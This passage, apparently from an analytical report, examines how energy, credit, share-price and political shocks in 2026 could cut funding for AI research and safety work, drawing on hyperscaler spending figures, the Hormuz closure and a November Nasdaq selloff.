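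Government funding for safety work depends less on share prices, at least until tax revenue falls, and its recent changes have been mostly political. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, with outside partners, launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under human control. The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more responsibility for national security and American competitiveness. Both economies were growing at the time. As with DARPA after 2001, a public body can change the kind of safety work it supports without being short of money.

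### Would a crash help or hurt safety rules?

Safety advocates could also lose influence in a crash. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that experts on advanced AI have earned trust by correctly predicting faster progress than most people expected. If share prices collapsed, politicians might decide that the experts had been wrong, even if the technology kept improving. Proposals to prevent catastrophes would lose the most support, because they depend on people believing that AI will become extremely powerful.

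Leicht wrote when many policymakers thought OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had been a disappointment. AI has progressed since then, so a crash would be harder to mistake for a failure of the technology. But investors can lose a fortune on a useful technology, as they did with the internet, and if AI companies turn out to be overpriced, voters may conclude that the dangers of AI were exaggerated too.

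Other campaigners see a crash as an opportunity. AI companies would have less money for lobbying, and their executives would be busy keeping them in business. Artists, environmentalists and workers who already dislike the industry could join safety groups in demanding limits on data collection, stronger labour protections or more liability for harmful products. Even these campaigners concede that rules about superhuman AI would become harder to pass, because the public would doubt that such AI was coming.

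Leicht expects much the same shift but considers it dangerous. He fears that populist politicians would use a crash to dismiss serious warnings and pass badly designed restrictions. The disagreement is more about whether the new rules would do any good than about which ones would gain support. For example, a limit on collecting data might slow AI development without showing whether a new model could help build a weapon.

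Earlier crashes led to new laws, mostly about whatever had visibly gone wrong. Congress tightened the rules for company accounts in 2002, after the accounting scandals that followed the dot-com boom, and passed a large banking law in 2010, after the financial crisis. By that pattern, a crash caused by overpriced AI shares would lead to rules that protect investors. There would be similar pressure for rules about the models themselves only if the crash followed a serious accident.

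### Which safety work survives?

Safety work is easier to defend when a paying customer wants it. DARPA kept funding security that the armed forces could use, but cut back on research that might help everyone in ten years. Companies had little reason to take over that research. The 2005 advisers noted that customers had only recently begun to care about security, and that a good security product is hard to sell because its benefit is that an attack does not happen. Today, a company that sells AI to banks has a strong reason to protect the banks' data from theft, but less reason to pay for research on problems that only much more capable systems would have.

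Microsoft cut its ethics team even though the team worked closely with products. The team's advice could delay a release, and few customers would have noticed the team's absence. Safety work that makes a product easier to sell is probably safer from cuts than work that gives a company reasons to delay a release.

Legal requirements help if someone enforces them. X answered the Australian regulator's questions late and incompletely, and it had removed all its public policy staff in Australia. The regulator had earlier fined X A$610,500 (about US$390,000) for failing to answer a different set of questions properly. The fine might cover one or two engineers' pay for a year, while X had cut 224 safety engineers. X refused to pay the fine and went to court.

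Companies may also protect only the safety work that inspectors can see. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which Cohn and Wardlaw discuss, found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of US workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries at such companies. The earlier study was small, but both findings could be true if companies under financial pressure follow the rules and cut training or maintenance that the rules do not cover. An AI company could likewise complete every test the law requires but close the team that looks for dangers nobody has written a test for.

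Research on distant risks has no customers, and usually no law requires it, so it depends on governments, a few wealthy donors and companies that choose to pay for it. After 2001 the National Science Foundation kept some long-term security research going because its budget did not depend on share prices or military needs. AI safety researchers whose main donors own AI shares, and whose other likely employers are AI companies, could lose both sources of money in the same crash.

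## How would a shock reach AI research in 2026?

A shock in 2026 would probably hurt AI research mainly through its reliance on borrowed money. The largest builders of data centres used to pay for them out of cash flow, but three of the biggest four now spend more than their operations bring in, and smaller cloud companies rely heavily on loans. The Iran war hardly affected chip production, but it helped to raise interest rates. In November, a fall in share prices after the US midterm elections hurt heavily indebted companies much more than Amazon or Google.

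### Who pays for AI now

Most of the money is capital expenditure by four hyperscalers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At the end of October they planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, up from about $640 billion in January. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. Although this isn't research spending, a cut in building would eventually affect researchers, because they run their experiments on the same kinds of chips that serve customers.

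Together, the four companies no longer generate enough cash from operations to pay for what they are building. In the third quarter, their cash spending roughly doubled from a year earlier, while cash flow from operations grew by about 10 percent, according to a broker's report in 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026). The combined shortfall was about $25 billion, and only Microsoft's operations covered its building costs.

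They have borrowed much of the difference. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 total and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, puts the share at 31 percent, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. The Fed's share is higher because it counts all borrowing tied to advanced computing and leaves banks out of the comparison. Other totals differ for similar reasons.

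| Amount | What it measures | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Over $305 billion | Bonds that hyperscalers will issue in 2026 | Bank of England |
| Over $680 billion | Debt tied to advanced computing that companies issued in 2026, up to October | Federal Reserve |
| Over $1.1 trillion | Public debt of this kind that companies still owe | Federal Reserve |
| Over $3 trillion | Future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven companies | Federal Reserve |
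| Just over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' debt plus commitments of this kind | Bank of England |

The $680 billion leaves out one type of private deal, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), so actual borrowing is higher. The $4 trillion measures what hyperscalers could have to pay, not losses, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Many of the payments are years away, and the companies would get computing power in return for most of them.

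These commitments support other companies' debts. Suppose a hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease on an unbuilt data centre. The developer shows the lease to lenders and borrows the cost of construction, so the loan appears in the developer's accounts instead of the hyperscaler's. The hyperscaler may also guarantee the building's value. If it guarantees $8 billion and the building is worth $5 billion when the lease ends, the hyperscaler owes $3 billion. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier part of the developers' debt.

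AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic pay for research with customers' fees and by selling shares, sometimes to their own suppliers. Quartz (2026) describes the BIS's concern about "circular" deals, in which a chipmaker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI company that then commits to buying its chips or computing power. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion and the AI company spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion with no money from outside customers. A shock that stopped the investment would also stop those sales. Share prices also matter more now to at least one hyperscaler, because Meta was selling $35 billion of stock in October, according to Second Order's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).

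Gulf investments in AI reportedly total about $300 billion, and Epoch AI estimates the yearly flow at tens of billions. Even $50 billion a year would equal only about 5 percent of what the nine cloud companies are spending. AI companies that rely on outside investors have more to lose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked 2025 memo that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest.

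Governments still pay for much university research, but they could find it harder to replace private money than they did in 2009. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that rising public debts leave governments less able to respond to another shock.

### Why the Hormuz closure hardly touched chip supply

Epoch AI published its analysis of the Iran war on 10 April, about six weeks after the fighting began. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas supply, and gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70 percent. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most AI chips and their memory, get 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from gas.

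The analysis starts with TSMC's electricity bill. TSMC used 25 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, and industrial customers in Taiwan paid an average of 3.81 Taiwan dollars for each:

25 billion × 3.81 = 95 billion Taiwan dollars, or about $3 billion

TSMC's electricity bill was roughly 3 percent of its revenue. If its electricity price rose by the full 70 percent, the bill would go up by about $2 billion, which TSMC could easily afford because its operating profit is more than half of its revenue. Electricity would have to cost almost 18 times as much to wipe out a 50 percent profit margin. Nvidia could also absorb some of the increase. If it sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000, TSMC's electricity accounts for at most about $300 of that $10,000.

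A power cut would do more harm to a chip factory than high energy prices. Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to ration power to other businesses before chipmakers, and Taiwan said that a major gas-producing country had assured it of supplies. Helium was also a concern, because chipmakers use it to cool wafers and about a third of the world's supply came from the Gulf. But the chip industry uses only about a quarter of the world's helium, so the other two thirds would be more than enough if chipmakers outbid other buyers.

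Data centres already running would probably stay open, even though they use much more electricity than chip factories. Power for one Nvidia H100 chip costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while renting out the chip brings in over $15,000. Projects still at the planning stage in Europe and Asia were more vulnerable, because a 10 to 20 percent rise in total costs could be enough to cancel some of them. American projects were safer because the country's gas export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not bid up the price of American gas.

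Iran struck Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf and threatened Stargate UAE, a huge site under construction for OpenAI. Epoch AI thought the loss of Gulf investment could matter more than the loss of Gulf data centres. In the 1970s, expensive oil had given oil sellers more money to put into computing, but in 2026 Gulf states could not ship much of their oil. Pipelines that avoid the Strait of Hormuz carried more than 5 million barrels a day in April, compared with the 20 million that used to pass through the strait. Exporting about a quarter as much oil, Gulf states would need the price to quadruple to earn the same income.

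### What has happened since April

The strait reopened in June, after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, and the oil price fell back towards $80 a barrel (World Oil, *Hormuz reopens, but obstacles remain as oil markets seek path to normalcy*, 2026). The peace lasted less than a month, and by mid-July the two countries were attacking each other again and the United States had reimposed its naval blockade of Iran (MarineLink, *Oil Surges to Four-Week High as US-Iran Trade Blows*, 2026). In August, American officials warned that the blockade could continue indefinitely (Mishra, *Oil climbs amid US warning of prolonged Iranian naval blockade*, 2026). Even when more tankers began to pass through the strait, Gulf oil exports stayed far below normal (Hilotin, *Hormuz tanker traffic shows signs of life*). On 3 November oil cost about $103 a barrel (market prices beside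 Financial News, *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?*, 2026).

Epoch AI's main prediction seems to have held up. The four hyperscalers spent 22 percent more in the third quarter than in the second, which would have been difficult without a steady supply of chips. Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to outside companies delivering data-centre capacity late.

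The war has had a larger effect through interest rates. Epoch AI mentioned wider economic damage as a risk it could not model. By late November the Bank of England was reporting that expensive energy had added to inflation and helped to push up interest rates. It also reported that government bond yields in several rich countries were near their highest in almost two decades. The Bank thinks AI companies' own demand for money may also be making borrowing more expensive for everyone.

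Higher rates do the most harm to companies that must keep borrowing. If a cloud company replaces $10 billion of loans at 7 percent with new ones at 10 percent, it pays another $300 million a year in interest. Investors had worried about the finances of smaller cloud companies since US interest rates climbed in late summer, so these companies were already weak by the November elections.

### The market fall of 5 November

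On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters across the country backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict data centres (Oreskovic, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, 2026). The overall stock market rose the next day, but data-centre shares fell. The selling spread on 5 November. The Nasdaq index dropped 5.5 percent, and the companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value (The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*, 2026).

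Shares in Amazon and Alphabet, which have large businesses outside AI, each fell by only 2.2 percent. Nvidia fell by 9 percent and its rival AMD by 17 percent, because fewer new data centres would mean fewer chip sales. Among the neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing power, CoreWeave fell by 10 percent and Nebius by 15 percent.

Investors were particularly worried about the new state governors, since states can hold up construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the data-centre capacity due in the United States in 2028. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, expected developers to abandon at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres they had planned, and up to 20 percent to face longer delays. He now thought growth in capital expenditure would peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029, though he still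 expected spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2027.

Fears about credit were more immediate. Lenders can insure themselves against a company's failure with a contract called a credit default swap. For CoreWeave, the annual price reached a record 12.7 percent of the amount insured, or $1.27 million to insure $10 million. If lenders would get back 40 percent of their money after a default, they would lose the other 60 percent, so the price implies a yearly chance of default of about

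12.7 ÷ 60 = 21 percent

Sellers of this insurance also charge extra for taking the risk, so they probably expected a lower chance than that. Even so, CoreWeave would have had to pay a very high interest rate on new loans.

The elections do not explain all of this. Limits on building should make existing data centres more valuable, yet investors sold shares in the companies that own them. They may have been worried about those companies' debts or unfinished sites. The vote seems to have triggered heavy selling by investors who already doubted that AI would earn back its cost. As those doubts grew, the Nasdaq had fallen by more than 500 points on four other days since mid-October.

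### Has anyone changed their spending plans?

Five days after the fall, CoreWeave reported strong results and raised its guidance for the year (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). The hyperscalers had published their plans shortly before the elections. They usually update these plans with their quarterly results, so any cut might not become public until early 2027.

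Early signs point to changes in where the money goes. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said on 4 November that every hyperscaler was considering whether to build outside the United States. Building abroad would avoid American limits but put more data centres in countries where a gas shortage can raise electricity prices. Microsoft was reportedly tightening oversight of some projects by Nebius and two other small providers. If other large customers do the same, neoclouds could find it harder to win the contracts they need in order to borrow.

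Share prices remained unstable. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week before the Bank of England published its report on 26 November, although prices partly recovered. The Bank still expected AI businesses to need even more financing in 2027.

### Will committed spending hold?

Optimists point out that much of the spending is already under contract. The Fed's $3 trillion includes "take-or-pay" contracts, which require a company to pay for computing power even if it doesn't use it. Amazon's cloud business said in October that it had sold out its capacity into 2028. Eren (2026) notes in *Building AI on credit* that long-term debt pays for a rising share of AI building. This should help companies in a short crisis, because they won't have to renew those loans for years.

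A crash might not spread far beyond AI. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes a stress test in which losses could reach $140 billion, less than the four hyperscalers spend on building in one quarter. Investors outside the regulated banking system would take most of the first losses, so the result does not look like a repeat of 2008. In *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees also judged the risks to the wider economy and financial system to be moderate.

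Pessimists reply that a contract offers little protection if the company that signed it cannot pay. If an AI company cannot pay its cloud provider, the provider may be unable to pay its lenders. The Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thinks trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that investors who cannot tell where the risk lies may sell more heavily when market sentiment changes. The Fed compares the AI boom to the telecoms build-out of the late 1990s, which ended with deep cuts at Bell Labs and AT&T Labs.

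The optimists have the better case about data centres that are already under construction, at least for the next year or so. But commitments that protect construction can leave research more exposed. Suppose that an AI company has revenue of $100 billion. It has promised $60 billion for computing power, spends $20 billion on sales and running costs, and uses the other $20 billion for researchers' pay and extra computing power for experiments. Then revenue falls by 10 percent:

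- before: 100 − 60 − 20 = $20 billion for research
- after: 90 − 60 − 20 = $10 billion for research

The company halves its research budget because it cannot reduce its other bills. Debts that fell due in 2008 had a similar effect on the companies that Mezzanotti and Simcoe studied. The company could instead raise money from investors, or give researchers some of the computing power that customers no longer want, in which case it might run more experiments with fewer people.

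### What each shock would hit first

The table applies this evidence to five kinds of shock. They can arrive together, as they did in 2026, when expensive energy raised interest rates before political limits hurt share prices. None of the five is likely to hit chip supply first, which would probably take a physical shock, such as a war over Taiwan or a long power cut there.

| Shock | Likely to suffer first | Why | Likely to suffer later |
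|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Planned data centres outside the United States | Expensive power makes some projects unprofitable | Start-ups, if Gulf funds invest less and interest rates rise |
| Share prices | Start-ups and AI companies about to sell shares | Investors pay less or wait | Research staff, once savings run low, and safety groups whose donors own AI shares |
| Credit | Data centres of smaller cloud companies | Lenders refuse to renew loans or charge much more | Experiments at AI companies that rent from them |
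| Weak demand | Research staff and experiments at AI companies | Revenue falls, but payments for computing power do not | Chip supply, as customers cancel orders and chipmakers postpone factories |
| Political limits | New data centres in the United States | States refuse or delay permits | Chipmakers' sales, then experiments from about 2028 |
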